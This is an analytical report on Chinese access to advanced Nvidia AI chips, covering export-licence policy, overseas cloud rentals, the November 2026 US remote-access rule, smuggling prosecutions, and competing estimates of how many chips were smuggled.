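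### Why Washington and Beijing each set limits

The Trump administration allowed H200 sales after trade negotiations with China and months of lobbying by Huang. There was a commercial case for keeping foreign customers on American technology, and Kessler also argued that export controls should change as the technology does. By late 2025 the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and American demand for new H200s had collapsed. IFP counts sales of 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024 and only 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

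Opponents in Congress object to the buyers. The House committee pointed out that the US Department of War lists some of them, including Alibaba and Tencent, as Chinese military companies.

IFP raises a separate objection, that making H200s for China could take manufacturing capacity from American orders. The H200 uses the same type of memory stack as Nvidia's newer B200, and memory makers had sold out their production for 2026. IFP calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for American customers. Each B200 has roughly 2.3 times the arithmetic rate of an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 H100e for every one that China gained.

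The calculation assumes that memory suppliers could not increase output at all, and it applies only to newly made chips. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers would have bought the 700,000 chips already in stock at the prices on offer. The argument is therefore much stronger against making new chips than against selling existing stock.

Chinese officials want to reduce dependence on American technology, but Chinese companies need more computing power than domestic chipmakers can supply. The limits reported in July were a compromise between these aims. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, while officials wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. This leaves Huawei and its domestic rivals a large protected market for the work in which their chips' slower arithmetic matters least.

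Each chip needs permission from both Washington and Beijing. Looser US policy adds nothing to China's supply while Beijing allows fewer chips than Washington does, as it did for most of 2026.

### Renting accelerators in other countries

A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad never takes possession of the chips. The owner of a data centre in, say, Malaysia or Japan buys and runs them. The Chinese customer sends its programs and data over the network, trains or runs a model, and copies the results home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that customers there often reserve capacity for five to seven years.

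Renting also gives access to chips that no Chinese company can buy. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At 2.3 H100e each, those chips equal about 34,000 H100e, more than three times the roughly 10,000 H200s that a large Chinese internet company had reportedly received by November 2026.

Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad that they could not buy without a licence. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance from the Bureau confirming that their foreign subsidiaries still need a licence to obtain such chips. A Tencent subsidiary in Japan would need one to buy 15,000 B200s, but Tencent could rent them from a Japanese owner.

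Renting computing abroad was generally lawful because of how the Bureau had interpreted the word "export". The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this interpretation to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which concluded that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. The Bureau repeated this in 2014. Because the customer received no hardware, nothing had been exported as long as it also received no controlled software or technology.

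Jensen Huang defended this arrangement before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and that remote access was a "feature" of the earlier policy. The first claim is close to true for a training run, but less so over several years, because a foreign government can end a rental but cannot easily take back a chip in Shenzhen.

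Rented and smuggled chips can also be hard to tell apart in records. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, diverted some of its chips to China. A chip taken from a Malaysian data centre to mainland China should be moved from the rental total to the smuggling total.

### How much computing power Chinese companies rent

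Cloud providers don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that the amount could be anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

The upper figure comes from subtraction. King began with Epoch AI's estimate of the AI chips that American designers had sold from 2022 to the end of 2025:

- about 20 million H100e sold worldwide
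- about 16 million after removing sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services
- about 11 million after removing the capacity that cloud companies had set aside for leading American AI developers
- about 9 million after a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers

The 9 million is everything that customers worldwide could have rented commercially. Chinese companies would have reached it only by renting all of it and leaving none for the rest of the world, so it is an upper limit and a very poor guide to their actual use.

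The 670,000 figure adds up rentals reported by journalists or announced by companies, so it misses any deal that stayed private. It may also include capacity that Chinese companies have reserved but cannot use yet, since part of the data-centre construction King examines in Malaysia has yet to be done. King thinks the real number is probably near this lower figure, if the reports are accurate. Analysts at ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million H100e using a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the total many thousands of times with random values for each uncertain quantity to show the spread of possible totals.

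A December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, provides another check. Rogelberg reports the center's estimate that about 13 per cent of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of the year. At the B300's factor of 2.3, that is about 138,000 H100e. If ByteDance accounted for all of the American share, China's remote access worldwide would be 138,000 ÷ 0.13, or about 1.1 million H100e. Including other customers would make the total somewhat higher.

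This is close to ChinaTalk's figure and not far above King's lower one. But the report's range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the agreement could be partly luck. Around 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 is a reasonable working estimate, though the true figure could realistically be half or double that.

Subtracting the chips China owns from the computing power its companies need would reveal a rental market of the size King describes only if both estimates were much more precise. ChinaTalk suggests using its demand estimate, about 2.8 million H100e, in this way. But its separate estimate of supply is almost the same, and a 20 per cent error in either figure would be about 560,000 H100e.

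Some of this capacity may never serve a Chinese AI developer. Rogelberg notes that ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's American business, so part of what it rents in the United States may support that service. Spending on overseas data centres is an even less precise measure of this supply, because it can include land, buildings and power as well as accelerators.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

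A new American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips. In February, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, had described reopened H200 sales and growing interest in cloud restrictions as "mixed signals".

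The rule works through the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced accelerators will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, or with a Chinese parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million in aggregate total processing power. The H100 scores 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

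12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100s

For the B300, which scores 54,000, the threshold is only 222 chips. The training run of 10²⁶ operations that 30,000 H100s could finish in a little over three months would take 758 H100s more than ten years. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about 45 times the threshold. The rule therefore leaves small rentals possible but covers any large enough for frontier training.

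The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so splitting a large contract among several such buildings does not avoid the limit. The rule also applies when an owner who bought chips for other customers later decides to rent them to Chinese customers. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying users headquartered in the United States.

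Attaching the control to hardware avoids a weakness in the Bureau's authority over services. For data centres in China, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* found that the Bureau could arguably regulate a cloud service if Americans took part in selling it, and otherwise could not. Nearly all the accelerators that Chinese companies want to rent are American designs, wherever the data centre's owner is based.

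The rule did not cut off existing rentals in November. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", so an estimate for December 2026 should still include the capacity rented abroad. Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. It calls the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A forecast for 2027 needs an assumption about how many licences the Bureau will grant, and there is no record of its decisions yet.

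Rogelberg points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Chinese companies have made little use of these so far, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that they prefer other countries because American agencies can gather intelligence more easily on American soil. That preference may weaken if foreign providers can no longer serve them.

Congress has considered closing this gap. The House passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but it has not become law. A milder proposal from June, described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, giving officials some information about who rents American chips.

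## Tracing chips through the gray market

Smuggled chips leave no licence record, and Nvidia does not book them as sales to China, so analysts have to work from criminal cases, customs data, purchasing notices and journalists' interviews with dealers. A dollar figure from any of these sources may refer to servers that someone ordered, bought, tried to ship or delivered, and analysts first have to find out which.

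### Where chips leave the authorised channel

Nvidia's accelerators usually reach a data centre inside servers, often eight to a machine. The server maker sells these directly or through a distributor or reseller. Each seller can check its own customer but knows much less about who buys from that customer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate in December 2026 that diversion was hard for the company to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*.

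*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers two routes most likely for large-scale smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers outside China and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company as a front, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip makers, and send some of them on to China. A cloud company's purchases attract less suspicion because it has an ordinary reason to order thousands of accelerators and may really run some of them for customers.

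Chips can also change hands after a lawful sale. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Chips could leave the authorised channel through such deals, but the finding doesn't show that these chips went to China.

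### The Supermicro case and Megaspeed

The largest case began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the server maker, but the Associated Press identified it as Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, of California.

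Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, ordered the servers using false documents that listed it as the final user. The manufacturer often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly say that at least $510 million of servers reached China, but that figure covers only about three weeks, from late April to mid-May 2025. Until a trial produces shipping records, an estimate of the total should range from $510 million, which assumes that nothing else got through in the two years, to $2.5 billion, which assumes that every server did.

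On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that replaced an earlier one and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen, as a defendant, as the Justice Department announced in *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Shao owns several companies, including one that develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department's statement in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers, arranged shipment to China, and used his companies to hide who was really placing the orders.

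US authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for possible chip diversion. Prosecutors now allege that it helped divert chips while posing as a legitimate cloud provider, which would make it an example of the second route CNAS describes. Megaspeed is not a defendant in the case, which charges three individuals.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court papers and news reports, gives some details of the new indictment. Supermicro's compliance staff reportedly put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers for Shao through a Japanese company. At eight accelerators per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips. But this is an alleged request to place an order, with no delivery figure. Some of those servers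 may also be part of the $2.5 billion, so adding the two could count them twice.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says that it is cooperating with the government and that the alleged conduct broke its rules.

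Megaspeed has said it is conducting an internal investigation and runs a "legitimate and lawful business", according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part. Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed, but promised to find out whether the company or its affiliates had been involved. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

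### Other prosecutions and dealers

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, which supports the figures in their case. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export" at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That total includes chips that never left the country. The Dallas Express reports that Hsu and the company received more than $50 million from China, and that the authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash. Because the seizures included cash, subtracting them from $160 million would not give the value of the chips delivered.

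The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, led to the arrests of Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, and Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), Yuan was charged with conspiracy to violate export controls and Gong with conspiracy to smuggle goods.

In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud rather than smuggling. The following month, they said the case involved $390 million of transactions. CNAS counts these as servers suspected of diversion, but the total doesn't measure how many chips reached China.

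Several newer cases involve other routes. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company whom they accuse of helping to smuggle $300 million of Nvidia servers through Malaysia and Singapore (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged attempt to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them through Thailand. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China (EconoTimes, 2026, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*).

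| Case | Amount | What the amount covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | Servers sold to Company-1 in 2024–25 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two defendants not in custody |
| Supermicro | at least $510 million | Part of the above, allegedly sent to China in about three weeks | As above |
| Singapore | $390 million | Transactions in a fraud case | Three people charged in February 2025 |
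| California | about $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled to China | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Hao Global | at least $160 million | H100s and H200s exported or intended for export | Guilty pleas in October 2025 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers | B300 servers that allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

The Taiwanese figure is the easiest to convert into computing power. If each server held eight B300s, the 74 delivered servers would contain 592 chips, or about 1,360 H100e at 2.3 H100e per chip. Using all 130 servers would overstate the delivered amount by three-quarters. Adding the dollar values in the table would be even more misleading, because they combine purchases, attempted exports and deliveries, and the $2.5 billion already includes the $510 million.

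Journalists have found a much wider trade than these cases. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that spring. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and people involved in the deals. Chinese dealers were openly offering B200s, which Nvidia has never been allowed to sell there. Dealers have a reason to exaggerate their stock, so their advertisements are weaker evidence than signed contracts.

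### Small purchases in public records

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts worth millions of dollars, and the suppliers lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

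C4ADS also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the universities paid, the total would buy about 440 chips. The average shipment, worth $268,000, would buy about nine, or little more than one eight-chip server. The servers in the Supermicro case were worth $510 million, 38 times as much as all 50 shipments, and allegedly moved in three weeks.

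C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents and its search of government records covered about six months. The findings are therefore useful as a minimum estimate and for identifying routes and buyers. They matter more for defence than for China's total computing power, because a laboratory that designs radar or simulates weapons may need only a few dozen good accelerators. Keeping such chips out of military research was one of the original aims of the controls.

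C4ADS reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. That total is not an estimate of smuggling, because it includes any machines that stayed in the company's data centres. An analyst who has already counted rented capacity in Southeast Asia would count some of the same chips twice by treating all of Megaspeed's imports as smuggled.

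### What a gray-market buyer gives up

The most obvious drawback of the gray market is the higher price. CNAS cites a report that one smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, which is $50,000 per H100, including the rest of the server. Prices can also change quickly, as those of H200 servers did in 2026, so a company cannot be sure it will be able to afford a second purchase.

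Nvidia told the Financial Times that it provides service and support only for authorised products, and that trying to build data centres from smuggled ones made no technical or economic sense. Buyers of smuggled chips therefore have to diagnose faults and find replacement parts without Nvidia's help, or pay someone else to do it.

If 5 per cent of the chips in a 30,000-chip cluster fail in a year, the owner needs 1,500 spares. At $50,000 each, they cost $75 million, compared with $1.5 billion for the original cluster. A large technology company could afford that, but finding 1,500 matching chips may be harder than paying for them.

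CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among the listings that stated their stock, those for complete servers averaged about 1,200 accelerators and those for separate cards about 400. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Even if every seller was honest, a buyer who wanted 30,000 accelerators would have to combine about 25 average server listings, probably with different models, ages and network equipment.

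Mixing different chips in one cluster slows training because the chips must repeatedly exchange results, and the faster ones wait for the slower ones. If 1,000 H100s and 1,000 A100s are each given the same amount of work, the whole group runs at the speed of 2,000 A100s. An A100 has about 32 per cent of an H100's arithmetic rate, so the group is equivalent to about 630 H100s, and the buyer would train faster with the 1,000 H100s alone. Engineers can recover some of the lost speed by giving the faster chips more work, but they must then write and test software for an unusual cluster.

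These problems matter much less to a company that runs trained models for users, because it can use unmatched servers and, when one breaks, loses only that server's capacity.

### Whether smuggled chips can train a frontier model

Nvidia's argument is convincing for buyers who collect chips from small dealers. At the 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, the 56 chips that C4ADS found in universities would take more than 140 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 2,400 H100s in the $120 million order would take a little over three years. They could complete a run one-tenth as large in about four months, and a run of that size is enough for serious model development but not for a frontier model.

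The argument is much weaker for a buyer supplied by a front company, which can order thousands of identical new servers from one manufacturer, as a legitimate data-centre operator would. At $50,000 per accelerator, the $510 million of servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 10,000 chips. In one cluster, 10,000 H100s could finish the 10²⁶-operation run in about nine and a half months, and the same number of B200s could finish it in about four. Company-1's full $2.5 billion would have bought about 50,000 chips.

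These counts are rough because $50,000 is a dealer's price for H100 servers. Supermicro may have charged Company-1 less for those and more for B200 servers. Prosecutors describe several customers and destinations in China, so the 10,000 chips probably did not all go to one cluster. To run a cluster, a buyer would also need switches, cables, power and a building ready for the servers.

Still, smuggled hardware might be able to support frontier training. The allegations describe enough chips, delivered quickly enough, for at least one large cluster. No Chinese developer has been publicly identified as having trained a frontier model on such a cluster, but this is weak evidence that none has, because a developer would have strong reason to hide it.

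A better argument against large smuggled clusters is that big Chinese companies could more easily rent B200s abroad, where the owner handled repairs. Smuggled chips made more sense for companies that wanted to keep their data in China, for buyers the US government had blacklisted, and for military institutes that no foreign provider would knowingly accept.

### Enforcement against diversion

Sellers are the first to check a customer, and some of their controls worked in the Supermicro case. Supermicro put Megaspeed on hold in February 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it that June. But prosecutors allege that Liaw, a senior Supermicro employee, kept supplying Megaspeed through other buyers despite the hold and pressed compliance staff to review suspicious orders faster.

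Inspectors can mistake replicas for working servers. In August 2025 Supermicro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers at Company-1's storage sites. According to prosecutors, the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for inspection because the real machines were already in China. They allegedly reused some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Counting cases and reading serial numbers is therefore weak evidence that the real servers are there. An inspector would have to switch on a random sample of the machines and check that the accelerators worked.

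The Bureau of Industry and Security also has few resources for this work. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit on three reported deals, while the Bureau's enforcement budget was about $55 million a year. Its total budget was $191 million, and the White House had requested $313 million for 2026. More inspectors would help, but they would need to know where to look, so CNAS also proposed that companies notify the Bureau whenever they export or re-export a controlled chip or transfer its ownership.

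It also recommended software that would let a chip's owner prove that the chip is outside China. One method is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Guangzhou is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 17 milliseconds. A reply to a Singapore server within 4 milliseconds would place the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. The reply must also carry a digital signature that only that chip can produce, or another machine could send the reply instead.

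A replica server would fail this test at once. But a smuggler can disconnect a real chip, and the check then shows only that the chip has stopped replying. Investigators could still learn which chip was missing and who had bought it within days, rather than at the next inspection.

The newest measure is a licence requirement for transit countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule on remote access, requires licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The requirement covers re-exports and transfers within those countries as well as exports to them, so a Malaysian company that sells its servers to another Malaysian company may need a licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries, and the Bureau threatens import restrictions and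 tighter export controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

EconoTimes reports that the goods in one Los Angeles case left the United States with valid-looking paperwork for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors said neither destination required a licence at the time. Such shipments now need one, so the Bureau can ask about the buyer before they leave. It could also make regular location checks a condition of the licence, as CNAS proposed.

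But smugglers have other routes. C4ADS traced shipments through India and Vietnam, and prosecutors allege that Liaw proposed using a Japanese company. None of these countries is among the five, although Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also restores older licence requirements for several other groups of countries. The exemption for companies headquartered in America depends on the exporter reporting the transaction. It is reasonable for a large cloud provider, but Hao Global was also an American company, and in a Tampa case prosecutors allege that a real-estate business acted as the buyer for chips bound for China.

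The rule could also increase demand for smuggled chips. If the Bureau refuses licences to many of the data centres that serve Chinese companies, customers who could previously rent B200s abroad will have more reason to pay a dealer's price for chips at home.

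## Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Nobody has counted the restricted chips that smugglers have brought into China. Epoch AI's estimate, published in April 2026, is the most detailed and puts the total at 660,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the computing power inside China at the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

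### Why there is no count

The companies best placed to count smuggled chips have little legal reason to do so. CNAS says American exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, which gives sellers an incentive to do the minimum checks and avoid learning more. CNAS reported in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit the bureau's investigations inside China.

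Governments along the route also lack records. A Malaysian minister said authorities there are struggling to enforce new chip rules because they don't have proper records of chip customers in the country (CNA, *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips*, 2026).

Analysts estimate how many chips were smuggled from either end of the route. At the export end, they add up the chips that allegedly left lawful channels and add an allowance for undetected cases. At the Chinese end, they estimate how many dealers sell restricted chips and how many chips each one sells. Journalists can find some dealers because reselling the chips is legal in China and dealers need customers. Nearly every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and reach a buyer, so the two methods should give roughly the same total.

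### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI starts with exports, counting 12 alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025 and excluding attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for 141,000 H100e and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, together almost 90 per cent of the total.

Even these case totals are partly estimates. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers into about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, or about $31,000 per chip. At a dealer's price of $50,000 per chip, the same money would buy only 50,000 chips.

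The model then discounts each case separately. For Supermicro, it assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of servers reached China, because prosecutors allege that most of the servers did but specify only $510 million. For Megaspeed, it counts anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit. Finally, it cuts the total by about 20 per cent to account for false or exaggerated reports.

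Finally, the model divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become publicly known. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is about 25 per cent. It based this partly on research into other hidden crimes, which found that investigators detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose earlier shipments.

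A simplified version of the calculation can be done by hand, using the middle of each range:

- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 = about 106,000 H100e
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 = about 55,000
- the other ten cases: about 30,000
- after the general discount: 191,000 × 0.8 = about 153,000

The table divides this figure, and the original 282,000, by three detection rates.

| Detection rate | Total if every alleged chip arrived (H100e) | Total after the discounts (H100e) |
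|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate for this side is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate, as in the last column, gives almost the same range. Better evidence on the detection rate would therefore narrow the estimate more than another year of work on the details of each case.

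Dividing 282,000 by 25 per cent gives more than twice Epoch AI's median of 530,000, mainly because it counts every alleged chip as delivered. Applying the discounts lowers the result to 610,000. The remaining gap probably comes from how the model distributes values within its ranges. The hand calculation uses half as the share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China. If the model's typical value is a quarter, using that instead would lower the hand calculation to about 520,000.

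Epoch AI gives the interval for the detection rate as 10–80 per cent in the main text and 10–60 per cent in a note. The note is probably closer to what the model used. Its median of 24.5 per cent is the square root of 0.10 × 0.60, as expected for a lognormal distribution, which is commonly used for quantities that could be several times too high or too low. With an upper end of 80 per cent, the median would be 28 per cent. The choice of interval has little effect on the central estimate but changes the low end, where the discounted total is 255,000 H100e at 60 per cent detection and 190,000 at 80 per cent.

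A single detection rate is also a crude assumption when two cases dominate the evidence. At 25 per cent, undetected smuggling is three times as large as detected smuggling, which would require several more operations on Supermicro's scale or a very large number of small ones. Big operations may be easier to catch. If investigators find half of the volume in cases as large as the top two, but only a tenth of the rest, the total is about 500,000 H100e, with nearly half of it from small smugglers. This total is similar to the single-rate estimate, which is some reassurance, but the two assumptions imply very different things about where the missing chips are.

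### From dealers' sales to a total

The second calculation multiplies the number of vendors by the volume each sells. CNAS developed this method for 2024, and Epoch AI adopted most of its numbers. The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 sellers openly advertising restricted chips and verified 25 of them. CNAS assumed the true number could be about half or double the 70, and used a range of 38 to 150 vendors.

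Sales per vendor are harder to estimate. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, but they also described single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. CNAS allowed for a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

Taking the geometric mean of each range's endpoints gives about 75 vendors selling 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 chips in the year. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely because they require two unusual values at once, so a Monte Carlo simulation rarely produces them.

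Epoch AI assumed that vendors' sales differ but that vendors share good and bad years. Fully independent sales would make the total look too certain, because high and low values would cancel out, while identical sales would make the range too wide. For 2025 it widened the range for the number of vendors to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists had reported a count. It also raised the maximum volume for April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, to allow for dealers as large as Gate of the Era. The Financial Times had reported that this company sold almost $400 million of chips in that period.

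Some buyers import chips themselves rather than through a visible vendor. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through intermediaries and scales up its estimate to include the rest. In the hand calculation for 2024, 118,000 ÷ 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips.

The model's estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This would be too high if dealers exaggerated their sales, or if one dealer sold chips to another and both counted them. Large private deals that no journalist heard about would make it too low.

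### Combining the two results

Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging their random draws, with more weight on the alleged cases because indictments give specific quantities. The combined estimate is 660,000, which is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite this weighting, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values.

Suppose, for example, that each method is equally likely to give 300,000, 500,000 or 1 million, so each has a median of 500,000. Averaging every result from one method with every result from the other gives nine values: 300,000, 400,000 twice, 500,000, 650,000 twice, 750,000 twice and 1 million. Their median is 650,000, higher than the median of either method, because a single high result pulls up the average of a pair.

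Averaging also narrows the interval, on the assumption that errors in one result tend to offset errors in the other. That assumption is only partly true here, because five of the 12 alleged cases also appear in the evidence on sales inside China, and the dealers in the Financial Times's reporting may have sold some of the same Supermicro servers that prosecutors describe. The interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow. A more cautious analyst could keep the two results separate and report a central range of 530,000 to 700,000.

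### Whether other estimates confirm it

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Besides the small vendors, its model included one to ten cloud companies acting as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 per cent of them. CNAS gave a 75 per cent chance that smugglers relied on small vendors alone and only a 20 per cent chance that they used both routes on a large scale. The remaining 5 per cent allowed for the framework being wrong. If the allegations against Megaspeed are true, CNAS gave too little weight to the cloud route.

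ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, with an interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It took the CNAS figure for 2024, counted each chip as one H100e, and added 312,000 H100e from its own simulation for 2025.

| Estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
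| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI's two years don't add up exactly because the median of a sum is not the sum of the medians.

Much of the disagreement is about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), reflecting CNAS's assumption that about a third of the chips were A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI's count of 280,000 chips is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's 216,000, but its H100e figure is 54 per cent higher because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were B200s or B300s.

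The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's dealer model uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. All three rely on the same small group of newspaper investigations. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also use the Supermicro indictment, which raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases depends least on CNAS, so its figure of 530,000 is the more useful check on the other two estimates.

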